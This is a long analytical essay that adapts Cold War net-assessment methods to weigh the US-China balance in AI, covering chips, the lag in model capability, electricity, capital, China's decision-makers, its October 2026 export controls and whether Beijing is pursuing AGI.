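Academics debated the same balance in the journal *International Security*. John Mearsheimer argued in *Why the Soviets Can't Win Quickly in Central Europe* (1982) that NATO could stop a Soviet blitzkrieg. He relied on the old rule of thumb that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength at the point of attack. Marshall had listed this 3:1 rule in 1966 among measures he considered extremely crude. Posen (1988), in *Is NATO Decisively Outnumbered?*, was also fairly optimistic. He credited NATO for its greater relative effort on command and logistics, made what he considered reasonable assumptions about mobilisation, and found the two sides' ground forces roughly equal.

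Eliot Cohen, the former military assistant in the Office, criticised both men in *Toward Better Net Assessment* (1988). Skypek cites the article as a warning against relying too much on force structure and posture (what units each side has and where it keeps them) and against separating military decisions from political ones. The second point is a problem for Posen's result, which depends on when NATO mobilises. If governments hesitated for a week because they feared provoking Moscow, the two sides might no longer be equal when the fighting began.

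Mearsheimer and Posen answered Cohen in *Reassessing Net Assessment* (1989). Logan (2013), in *China's Military & the US-Japan Alliance in 2030*, calls the wider debate "exceptionally acrimonious". Cohen's charge fits Posen less well than Mearsheimer, because Posen's finding rested partly on command and logistics. Mearsheimer defended the 3:1 rule in a separate article, which Wikipedia's *John Mearsheimer bibliography* describes as a response to criticism of how he had applied it. Joshua Epstein, one of the main critics, published a rebuttal the same year.

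Attackers in McQuie's battles often won with much less than a 3:1 advantage, but this doesn't settle the argument, because his ratios cover whole battles and the rule concerns the point of attack. The war in Europe never happened, so nobody could check any of the measures against its outcome. People still disagree. White (2017) says in *Mearsheimer's Folly* that Mearsheimer's statements about NATO's capability were "clearly wrong".

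Leonard Sullivan took a different view in a paper in GAO's *NATO-Warsaw Pact Conventional Force Balance* (1988), a collection for Congress. He argued that there was no single balance, only differing perceptions of one, and that what to count depends on the purpose. To judge whether Europe was stable, an analyst might need to count only weapons that could be used to invade and would be ready within 10 to 30 days. To judge whether NATO could defend itself, the analyst would also have to include reserves, stockpiles and civilian industry. On this view, some of the quarrel was avoidable, because the same side could be ahead in a surprise attack but behind in a long war.

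### Marshall and the navy's charts

In the Department of Defense's *Comments on the US/Soviet Navy Net Assessment* (1974), since declassified, Marshall responded to Rear Admiral Harry Train's comparison of the American and Soviet fleets. He agreed with its general message but told Train that the measures were "still rather crude" and that any moderately sophisticated critic could attack them.

Train's charts matched American aircraft carriers one for one with Soviet missile ships and left out submarines armed with torpedoes. They also showed the balance reversing dramatically once the United States deployed Harpoon, a new anti-ship missile. Marshall asked why the navy had not deployed it earlier if reversing the balance was so easy, whether the Soviets would do nothing in the meantime, and whether Harpoon was really that good. If one purchase can reverse the balance on a chart, the chart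 probably leaves out too much of the competition.

He also questioned the claim that the Soviets could build ships faster. Between 1968 and 1972, a hard period for the US Navy, the United States built 1,513,000 tons of warships and support ships, compared with the Soviet Union's 511,000.

He also objected that the comparison ignored American and allied fighters based in Iceland and Norway, which could shoot down Soviet bombers before they reached the fleet. Another objection was that the two navies had different jobs. The Soviets had "the easier role of spoilers", while the United States needed to move troops and supplies across the sea. Parity might therefore be enough for the Soviet Union but not for the United States.

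As a replacement, Marshall suggested plotting how many tons of ordnance each side could deliver at different distances. The line for a missile would drop sharply at its maximum range, whereas the line for a carrier aircraft would slope gently, because an aircraft can carry less the further it flies. This would put carriers and missile ships on the same scale without counting them as equal. But Marshall admitted he did not really know what to suggest. An assessor using this measure would also still have to estimate how much of the ordnance would hit its target.

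### Four questions to ask of a measure

James Roche and Barry Watts, who had both worked for Marshall, argued in *Choosing Analytic Measures* (1991) that the choice of measure can largely determine an analyst's conclusion. They said no formula can make the choice, because it depends on the objective and the circumstances. Watts's later book adds more cases. In November 1942, German submarines sank nearly 730,000 tons of Allied shipping, while Germany lost 13 submarines. Watts thinks the evidence is against the common conclusion that Germany had come close to cutting Britain's supply line, and he says monthly losses reveal little about why the Allies eventually won.

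Even without a formula, an assessor can screen out poor measures. The US-Soviet comparison suggests four questions.

*Does the measure bear on the outcome that matters?* In 1956 the United States had 35 times as many long-range bombers and missiles as the Soviet Union. By 1970 the Soviets had slightly more, but the United States still had 2.7 times as many warheads on its bombers and missiles. Warheads are the better starting point for estimating how many targets each side could destroy, though an ally worried about American decline might have looked only at the missiles.

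*Does the result hold across scenarios?* In the 1960s, naval analysts often studied a war fought entirely at sea, in which neither side bombed ports. The US fleet did well in these studies except against submarines, so the studies suggested buying more anti-submarine forces. Marshall thought that a short NATO war or a limited war in the Persian Gulf was more plausible, and that the navy would then need more numerous and flexible offensive forces. An assessor should repeat the comparison for each plausible scenario and report any change in which side is ahead.

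The factor that best explains an outcome may be hard to observe. Watts describes 112 air battles between American and North Vietnamese aircraft in the early 1970s in which at least one side lost a plane. In 81 per cent of them, the losing crew either did not know it was under attack or found out too late. Awareness of the situation therefore explains air combat much better than numbers do, but nobody can measure it in advance. Assessors have to use things that contribute to it, such as realistic training and radar aircraft. Marshall faced a similar problem with the Soviet defence burden, which outsiders could only estimate.

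*Does the rival use it too?* Soviet officers also wanted more than a simple count. In a text released by the CIA (1976), they adjusted for differences in range, armour and rate of fire, and a companion text proposes the ground division as a common unit. Their weights could still be very different from American ones. In the tank and gun example, a Blue analyst who values a gun at four tanks would feel safe, while a Red general using Tatarnikov's weights would think he was far ahead. To deter an attack, Blue needs to know the general's calculation, even if it is wrong.

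Rivals may not agree on what to monitor. At a 1958 conference on preventing surprise attack, Western delegates wanted to monitor missiles and bombers, while the Soviets wanted to monitor ground forces. Each side tried to convince the other. Marshall thought the West could instead have proposed a trade in which the Soviets monitored Western troops and the West monitored Soviet missiles.

Assessors should also be careful with figures a rival announces. Tatarnikov's scores valued an attack aircraft at two or three tanks, but according to Sullivan, the Soviets had proposed trading 20 to 40 of their tanks for each Western aircraft, so at least one of those ratios was probably a bargaining position.

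## Measuring the US-China balance in AI

In 2026 the United States leads China in chips, money and released AI models, but Chinese developers reach each new level of model performance within months. The evidence for this varies a lot in quality, and the best comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for NIST, the American standards agency. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), that open-weight Chinese model was about eight months behind the frontier in April.

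Many public figures on computing power come from Epoch AI, a research group that works from satellite images, company disclosures and chip sales. It counts in "H100-equivalents", after a widely used Nvidia chip. Its *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives an estimate of 81,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), which the bank's Center for Geopolitics wrote for its clients, is a convenient source of figures on money and electricity. Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports hacking scores from a joint British and American government test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

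| Measure | Latest figure | Trend | Source | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Horinger has 7% of the capacity of the largest American AI data centre | Huawei is gaining on Nvidia in memory but losing ground in chip performance | Epoch AI | Chips that China imports or smuggles |
| Models | Chinese lag of about 8 months | Much shorter than a few years ago, unclear within 2026 | NIST | Models that developers have not released |
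| Electricity | Data-centre capacity of 53.7 GW in the US and 31.9 GW in China | China's advantage in energy supply is growing | JPMorganChase | How much capacity is idle or does other work |
| Capital | American firms spent $490 billion on AI in 2025 | Rising | JPMorganChase | Chinese state support, and what the money buys |
| Talent | China has a "deep bench" of AI engineers | Unclear | JPMorganChase | How many there are and where they work |
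| Diffusion | Downloads of Chinese and American models about equal in 2025 | China gaining | JPMorganChase | Whether anyone uses a model after downloading it |
| Military use | Hacking test: 32.2% for Kimi K3, 76.2% on average for top US models | Unclear, though a newer Chinese model seems much better | Shen | Whether armed forces use such models, and how well |

### Chips and electricity

The American data centre in the first row is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes as the largest in the world. Chip production is a better guide to the balance between the countries than the size of single sites, since China could build many smaller ones. AI chips need very fast memory close to the processor, and Chinese firms cannot yet make much of it. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of this memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as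 much in 2028.

An assessor who stopped there would conclude that China was closing most of the gap. But Nvidia's chips also do more computing for each gigabyte of memory, and Epoch expects that advantage to grow from nearly three times to nine times. Multiplying the two numbers gives the gap in total computing power:

2026: 73 × 3 ≈ 220

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

The gap in memory shrinks to less than a sixth of its present size, while the gap in computing power only halves.

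These figures cover one company's output, and China also obtains foreign chips. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers have moved about $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia. The Council on Foreign Relations, in an article that argues for keeping American export controls, estimates that selling China three million H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. A change in American export policy could therefore affect China's chip supply faster than any progress at Huawei.

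Chip counts can also make China look stronger than it is. Epoch AI calls the software for Chinese chips bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, so developers probably get less out of the chips than a count suggests. A national total also overstates the computing power that leading American laboratories have for building new models. Epoch AI puts the world's AI computing power at about 20 million H100-equivalents and finds that frontier developers use less than half of it.

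Even the unit used to measure computing capacity is imperfect, because running a model also depends on memory and on how fast chips communicate. Epoch estimates that the capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

The United States has 1.7 gigawatts of data-centre electricity capacity for every gigawatt in China, according to the table. JPMorganChase also repeats an estimate that up to 80 per cent of China's data centres may be idle because China cannot get enough advanced servers to fill them. If that meant 80 per cent of capacity, and every American centre was busy, the ratio of capacity in use would be more than 8 to 1. The estimate comes from a March 2025 article, so it may be well out of date.

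JPMorganChase expects energy to increasingly favour China, and it lists the widening energy gap as a constraint on America's lead in hardware. But extra power helps only if there are chips to use it, so China's electricity would matter much more if its shortage of good chips eased. At Horinger, for example, Epoch projects that power supply will double by early 2028, from 170 to 351 megawatts, while computing power will rise by about three-quarters.

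### How far behind are Chinese models?

CAISI tested DeepSeek's model in five areas: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the results using a statistical method based on one that examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. On CAISI's scale, 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task. If a model had a 50 per cent chance of solving a task, 200 more points would raise that chance to 75 per cent, and 400 more would raise it to 90 per cent.

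Other estimates of the lag are a little shorter. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's estimate of four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu, with the best closed models on Epoch's index of hacking ability. These estimates use different tests and models, so an estimate of eight months in April and a later one of four months do not show that the lag has halved. The longer trend is clearer, since China was once up to five years behind in the most advanced AI, according to DW (2026), and is now a few months behind.

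Hacking shows how quickly a single test result can go out of date. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), one of the tests that the British and American governments used in July measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3's overall score was less than half the American average. In September, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

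The second result comes from a joint report that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published in November. The committees' Republican chairmen conclude that Chinese models no longer "remain safely six months behind" in areas such as hacking. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a lag of five months, and Barry's index still shows a lag of six or seven months. The chairmen's better point is that Zhipu's model is open-weight, so anyone can remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

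Benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, are better at showing who is ahead than by how much. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026), an Oxford study, uses benchmark scores to adjust AI prices for quality. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data barely changed the order of the models, but it changed the estimated yearly price fall by two-thirds of its original value. Benchmarks also stop showing a gap between the two countries once the best models from each answer nearly every question correctly, even if those models differ greatly on harder work.

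High scores don't guarantee useful work either. In November, Epoch gave some of its staff's real tasks to six models, including the two at the top of its own capability index. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

CAISI's comparisons are also limited to released models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes charts in which Anthropic revealed three unreleased models, dated August, September and November. The November model is well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. OpenAI has also shown results from an unreleased November model. The American lead could therefore be longer than released models indicate, unless Chinese companies are also holding models back. They may do so more in future, because Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

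### What a seven-month lag is worth

Most of these estimates fall between four and eight months, so seven is a reasonable, if slightly high, working figure. One way to judge the significance of a seven-month gap is by how much cheaper a given level of performance becomes in that time.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks at different dates. In January 2025, for example, it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75 per cent on a test of doctoral-level science. Less than 18 months later it cost four hundredths of a cent. On average, the cost of a given score fell 13-fold a year. Over seven months that comes to:

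13^(7/12) ≈ 4.5

Suppose an American model first reaches some level of performance in January, when a task costs $1. A Chinese developer reaches the same level in August, when the cheapest way to do that task costs about 22 cents. With the same budget, Chinese users could do 4.5 times as many tasks in August as Americans could in January. With a fifth of the budget, they could still do nine-tenths as many. A follower short of money or chips can therefore put a capability to wide use soon after reaching it.

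This doesn't help the follower overtake the leader. In August, Americans can also do the old task for 22 cents, and they have a model that is seven months better.

The average also hides how much the decline slows over time. Costs fall 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a level, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Over seven months, the faster rate would cut the cost 12-fold and the slower one 2.5-fold. A follower seven months behind is working at levels that are still new, so the actual fall in cost is probably nine- or tenfold.

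The calculation covers only the cost of running a model, although the follower has to train one first. It also assumes that the follower can use the cheapest model available, which may be American. But China blocks American models, and its developers may have to run their own on worse chips. Nils Lehr, commenting on the article, added that investors have let AI companies sell at a loss, so prices may have fallen faster than costs.

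The biggest omission is probably the difference between the cost of reaching a test score and the cost of finishing a job. Zhu estimates that posted prices, adjusted for quality, fell by only about half per year, or about 1.5-fold over seven months. The cost of a completed task stopped falling because newer models reason at length before they answer, and the extra text cancelled out the lower price per word. The two studies measure different things, since Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest option and Zhu follows prices across the market. But a follower that wants finished work might get a much smaller discount than 4.5-fold, or none.

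The cost of old capabilities also doesn't show what the leader can do with seven months of exclusive use. The leader might use its model to find and repair flaws in its own networks, break into other people's, or build the next model. If using the model to build its successor works well enough, the lag will grow, and a calculation that assumes a constant seven months will be wrong.

### Training takes less compute than outsiders thought

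Analysts often estimate how much computing power a developer used to train a model, then work out who else has enough to do the same. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that outsiders have usually overestimated the computing power used to train Claude. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

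An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed. By a rough calculation, if all the chips at Horinger worked together at 40 per cent of full speed, they would complete 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks, so one Chinese data centre with Chinese chips could in principle do a training run of that size. DeepSeek reportedly used Huawei chips to train V4, which suggests that the software problems can be overcome.

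China's chip shortage may still hold back its developers, because they also need computing power for experiments before a training run and for serving users afterwards. In IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish credits better algorithms for much of the recent progress and says he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. If he is right, a Chinese developer might need far more than 10²⁶ operations to get the same result.

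The word "most" also qualifies Anthropic's statement. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov notes that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models having used more. Those models matter most in a comparison of frontiers.

### Money, people and armed forces

JPMorganChase put American AI spending in 2025 at $490 billion, while Segal reported $109 billion of private investment for 2024. The two figures probably cover different things, so they don't show that spending more than quadrupled. Comparing one company's spending over time is safer. According to Epoch, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Horinger cost an estimated $6.4 billion to build.

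China's spending is harder to measure. The House committees say that leading Chinese developers keep operating at a heavy loss with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing, and much of this support would not appear in a count of private investment. American spending may also achieve less than its size suggests. JPMorganChase notes that the productivity gains investors are counting on have not yet appeared in the wider economy.

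The best evidence on talent is indirect. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier despite having much less computing power, which suggests that their engineers are very good. The House committees instead attribute much of China's apparent progress to American models, saying that Chinese developers harvested the models' outputs through fraudulent accounts and used them to build similar capabilities.

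Both explanations could be true, and an outsider cannot easily tell how much each contributes. One test would be whether the lag grows after American companies get better at blocking the harvesting. If it stayed the same, the engineers would deserve more of the credit.

Public evidence is weakest on military use. JPMorganChase notes that neither government has much reason to disclose its progress or its problems. The American military's use of Claude in operations against Iran shows that the military had access to a frontier model, but not how much the model helped. Tests of models' hacking ability are the closest public substitute for evidence of military use, but they don't measure how well a military unit would use a model.

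### Chinese models in American companies

Many American companies run Chinese models, which complicates counting those models as a Chinese strength and American companies' use of AI as an American one. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes the House committees' three main examples: Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. The committees found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough.

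IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes how two American companies use Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, on servers in the United States. They help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and they summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company has paid the developers, so measuring adoption by sales would miss this use.

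The committees' first finding is that American use of Chinese models is already widespread and that much of it is hard to track, so its extent is difficult to know. Three companies are too few to represent the American economy. The chairmen also want Congress to act, and they compare Chinese models to Huawei's telephone equipment, which the United States later paid billions of dollars to remove.

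That comparison is only partly right. A Chinese developer cannot switch off a model that Airbnb has already downloaded, and running it on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. American companies do depend on Chinese developers for future versions. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and DoorDash estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system could take six months. Chinese models can also behave differently from American ones in ways that the committees fear ordinary tests won't detect.

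When Airbnb uses a Chinese model to provide cheap customer service, the American economy benefits and Chinese technology gains a user. Which country this favors depends on whether the contest is about whose economy gains more from AI or whose technology the world builds on. An assessor should record both effects without adding them up.

### JPMorganChase's verdict

JPMorganChase also divides the competition into seven parts, but slightly different ones: policy, hardware, models and software, finance, socioeconomics, energy, and military and security. Its scorecard shows who is ahead in each and how the balance is shifting. JPMorganChase describes these ratings as its own qualitative judgments. It concludes that the United States has a meaningful overall lead, but one that is narrower and more fragile than people usually think.

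The figures above mostly support this, especially on hardware and money. The bank's report also improves on a table of separate measures by following the links between them. For instance, energy limits how many chips a country can run, and revenue from models pays for the next round of research.

The bank's claim that benchmarks exaggerate the gap between models is less secure. Its own chart of model performance comes from the CAISI evaluation that found an eight-month lag, and two months after the bank published, Kimi K3 did badly on a hard practical task. The bank is mainly thinking of everyday business uses, where companies will often choose a model that is 90 per cent as capable and much cheaper. That may well be true of customer service, but in hacking or research the last 10 per cent can determine whether a task is possible.

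The bank also says that China is gaining in the areas where a lead is hardest to reverse. But it quotes a forecast that no Chinese maker of lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, will threaten the Dutch leader ASML for at least a decade. America and its allies therefore also have a lead that is hard to reverse.

### A provisional diagnosis

If the United States is Blue, the answer to Marshall's first question is fairly clearly that it has a problem. The United States is ahead, but a lead of several months leaves little time to use a new capability, or to prepare for its dangers, before Chinese developers have it too. Confidence that the United States leads in chips and released models can be high, because government tests, Epoch's estimates and a bank's review all support that conclusion.

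The size of the lead is less certain. Four to eight months is a fair range for released models, but confidence in it is moderate because unreleased models could lengthen the lead. The gap in chip production is very large, but the gap in chips that developers can use is smaller by an unknown amount because of imports and smuggling. The evidence on talent, diffusion and military use is too thin to support a number.

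Over several years, America's lead in AI models has shrunk from years to months. It is hard to tell whether America's overall position has kept worsening during 2026, because China is gaining in electricity and in the spread of its models, while American companies are increasing their spending very fast and Nvidia's chips are pulling further ahead of Chinese chips in performance.

Skilled engineers, state support and the harvesting of outputs from American models have probably all helped China, though outsiders can't measure how much each contributed. China has also benefited from American shortcomings, since companies such as Airbnb adopted Chinese models when no American developer offered the same mix of price, performance and flexibility. Confidence in this last point is moderate because it rests on what a few companies told investigators about their choices. A new CAISI evaluation that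 put the best Chinese model within three months of the American frontier, or more than a year behind it, would be a good reason to redo the whole diagnosis.

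## Finding asymmetries and studying how the rival decides

Measurements show where competitors differ today. To judge which differences will last, an assessor has to find out what produced them, which usually means studying organisations. Bracken's account of Soviet design bureaus shows how this can change a forecast. An analyst who thought Moscow had built a missile to exploit an American weakness would expect production to stop once the United States fixed the weakness, but one who knew that a well-connected bureau had won the funding would expect the bureau to keep building missiles.

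General Motors made the mistake of watching Ford while Toyota competed differently. An American AI laboratory could do the same by comparing its models' test scores with those of other American laboratories while Chinese companies put cheaper models into factories.

Analysts should therefore study the organisations that make a rival's decisions, rather than treat the rival as a single mind. Bracken suggests identifying the measures of success that drive an opponent's behaviour. In 2006 he applied this rule to China and several other countries, where civilian defence scientists were gaining influence as infantry generals lost it. Analysts of nuclear proliferation who treated each state as one rational actor were missing this change.

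### Who decides in China

Xi Jinping sets the broad aims. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a timeline by MERICS, a German institute that studies China, he told the Politburo in April 2025 that China needed an "independent and controllable" system of AI hardware and software. Other people have to decide which companies to support and what to regulate first.

The Carnegie Endowment (2024) traced how China came to regulate recommendation algorithms and synthetic media such as deepfakes. The Communist Party's old worries about online content started the process, but mid-level officials, academics, journalists and policy researchers at technology companies laid the foundations for the rules. Several ministries share authority over AI. Ten agencies jointly issued rules on ethics reviews of AI research in April 2026, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and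 Support*.

Local governments provided two-thirds of China's science and technology funding in 2022, according to Williams (2025) in *Winning the Defining Contest*. The city of Hefei alone manages 12 government-backed venture funds. Officials who attract a successful industry can rise in the Party, so cities compete fiercely. Even Moutai, a state-owned liquor maker, has created two funds to invest in semiconductors and biotechnology. Guizhou province controls Moutai, and an analyst would learn more by asking what the province gains from these investments than by asking how they fit into a national chip strategy. Falling property and tax revenue now threatens this local funding.

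This evidence covers regulation and local investment. Xi and the military probably control defence AI more tightly, and outsiders can see much less of it.

### What "AI Plus" aims at

The State Council, China's cabinet, published the "AI Plus" action plan in August 2025 to bring AI into ordinary use. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026) lists manufacturing, health care, drug discovery, scientific research, education and government services among the targets of this and earlier national programmes. Robotics is also a priority of the latest five-year plan and of a new $138 billion state venture fund.

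Growth is only part of the aim. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Chinese officials want widespread AI use that they can monitor and steer at every level of the economy. A hospital system that runs on approved models, for example, is easier to supervise than one where every doctor picks their own chatbot.

The blog post *Beijing Just Dropped a Five-Year Plan, and AI Got Top Billing* (2026), citing MERICS, lists the plan's main targets as 70 per cent AI penetration across industries by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Such targets give local officials a reason to report high adoption whether or not AI makes anyone more productive. An assessor should therefore treat the official adoption figures with some suspicion and look for changes in output or costs. Arcesati also warns in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that fully embracing AI does not guarantee success.

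### How far the companies follow the state

Some company leaders have aims that go beyond the government's programmes. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chan writes that people in China's industry talk less about AGI, but names DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as exceptions. Wu has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal.

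Liang said in 2024 that his problem was bans on advanced chips, never money. When the United States later relaxed its controls on the H200, Beijing limited imports to protect Chinese chipmakers. A laboratory that wanted the best model soon would have preferred to buy the chips. Companies seem to follow the state most closely where officials control something the companies need, such as chips or licences, and less closely when choosing what to research.

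Egypt Independent reports that a shortage of chips and capital also helps to explain why so many Chinese companies release open-weight models. A company with few chips cannot serve millions of foreign customers from its own data centres, but those customers can download the model and run it on their own computers. Chan adds that companies hope to build a large base of users and software around a free model, then sell support and installation help. The shortage also pushed companies towards efficient designs. Many of their models activate only some of their parameters for each piece of text, and some store parameters as less precise numbers to save memory.

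The government has since adopted open release as foreign policy. Xi promoted open-source AI at a Shanghai conference in July 2026 and challenged American influence over the rules for the technology, according to AsiaOne's *Xi pitches China as leader of new global AI order* (2026). Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) links China's wish to set those rules to the quality of its latest models. But open release probably owes at least as much to companies coping with a shortage as to a national plan. If so, companies that obtain enough chips and paying customers may start to keep their best models to themselves, despite Xi's support for openness.

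### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control list, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a state media report, describes a proposed ban on exporting the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data. The ban would also cover AI agents that serve defence, core government work or key information infrastructure. Exporters would need permission to export other technologies, including AI that helps find software flaws.

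The exceptions are generous. In CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson says that the controls would not cover technology already made public through open-source releases or papers. New open-source releases would get automatic licences, as would Chinese companies' own computing centres abroad. According to a second answer, in Yicai's *商务部：有关措施正式实施后 绝大部分人工智能技术仍可以自由出口* (2026), a foreigner could still use a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface, but installing it on servers abroad would count as an export.

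The spokesperson gives safety, including keeping AI under human control, as one reason and says the ministries consulted major companies beforehand. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the controls as part of the competition with Washington. Both motives could be real. The draft gives security officials a ban on the most sensitive exports, lets companies keep their foreign users, and gives the commerce ministry a register of who is exporting what. That looks like a bargain among organisations, but a single careful planner might have written the same rules, and outsiders cannot see the negotiations.

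Exporters already have to register before sending the listed technologies abroad. *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing within a week of the announcement. This suggests that officials were in no hurry to stop them. A harder case would be a general-purpose model that is very good at finding software flaws, because it could qualify for easy terms as an open release and still contain a capability that the ministries want to restrict. If officials refused to let a company release it, outsiders would learn a good deal about who wins when these aims conflict.

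### Is Beijing racing to AGI?

Chan argues that Chinese policymakers take AI very seriously but do not organise policy around AGI. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), he calls them "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". He says they treat AI much as they treated computers and the internet, as a technology that becomes far more valuable when it spreads. He also points out that Chinese companies concentrate on efficiency, adoption and physical products.

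The companies' behaviour is the weaker part of this case, because Chan himself attributes some of it to necessity. A company that cannot buy enough chips will work on efficiency whatever its ultimate goal. Beijing's limits on H200 imports are better evidence. A government that expected AGI within a few years, and a permanent advantage for whoever built it first, would probably have let in every chip on offer. But a government that thought AGI was further away and wanted to build it on Chinese hardware might also have limited imports.

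The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* makes the best case that the Chinese government does want AGI. The city of Beijing and the science ministry backed an institute for general AI in 2020. In 2023 the city adopted measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI" (探索通用人工智能新路径), and Anhui, Shanghai and the Chinese Academy of Sciences started their own programmes. Xi told the Politburo in 2025 to seize the opportunity and win the advantage (占领先机、赢得优势) in AI. The foundation argues that frontier research and diffusion support each other, so evidence of one does not count against the other.

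A national plan followed in March 2026. The Chinese text in *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* includes a promise to explore development paths for general AI (探索通用人工智能发展路径). Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The phrase takes up less than half a sentence in about 140 pages.

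The Chinese wording is also ambiguous. 通用 can mean "general-purpose", and the industry ministry used it that way in June 2025, when it contrasted general large models (通用大模型) with ones built for particular industries. Counting official uses of 通用人工智能 therefore does not show how many officials mean human-level AI. Some of the local evidence looks more like ordinary diffusion. Inner Mongolia's "general AI" competition, for example, drew more than 120 enterprises and came with a centre for integrating AI into industry. The foundation claims that Xi's 2018 speech presupposed AGI, though he did not use the term, but the same could be said of almost any speech in favour of AI research.

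*Wuhan's AI Development*, from Georgetown's CSET, contains a better argument against Chan. Some Beijing scientists think AGI could come from combining large models with agents that learn by acting in natural surroundings, and Wuhan is testing this approach with state support. If they are right, some of the robots that Chan counts as evidence of different priorities could be part of another route to AGI. An assessor would have to look at what the robotics laboratories are trying to learn, since a humanoid robot on a car assembly line is consistent with both explanations.

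Chinese companies may also be changing their minds about advanced AI. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist talks openly about AI that improves itself. His impression is that Chinese AI companies are starting to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

The Chinese government is probably not racing to AGI the way leading American laboratories are, though it funds AGI research and some Chinese companies want AGI more than it does. Confidence in this should be moderate, since the most important decisions are secret. Strong evidence that the government is racing would include a central project that gave most of China's best chips to one or two laboratories, an AGI deadline in a national plan, or a sudden end to the limits on Nvidia imports.

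### Mirror-imaging on both sides

American advocates of a race to AGI may be attributing their own labs' ambitions to Beijing. The Wire China reports that prominent think tanks and commissions are calling for an AGI Manhattan Project amid fears of losing to China. In ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a debate between a believer and a sceptic, the sceptic points out that being fully committed to AI is different from racing to AGI, and that Beijing's earlier priorities were narrow tools such as facial recognition.

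The Jamestown Foundation makes the related mistake of treating China as a single decision-maker. It describes one state-directed project, although its own evidence includes cities and provinces running separate programmes with separate subsidies. Americans who think their own country should care more about diffusion may make the opposite error, too readily seeing Chinese officials as the sensible planners they would like to have at home.

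There is less public evidence of Chinese mirror-imaging. An official who is used to companies following the Party could easily read American export controls, data centres and laboratory announcements as parts of one plan. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic would be hard to explain as part of such a plan. Chan says the export controls shocked the whole Chinese system into prioritising self-sufficiency, but that may have been a sound response to losing access to chips, whoever was behind the controls.

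### America's own design bureaus

A Chinese analyst who followed Bracken's rule would start with a few American companies. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, far more than the federal government spends on AI research. Chan says a race among the laboratories to reach AGI first is driving this spending. David Edelman, a former White House technology official who appears with him on the Brookings podcast, adds that some of the laboratories say they exist to develop AGI.

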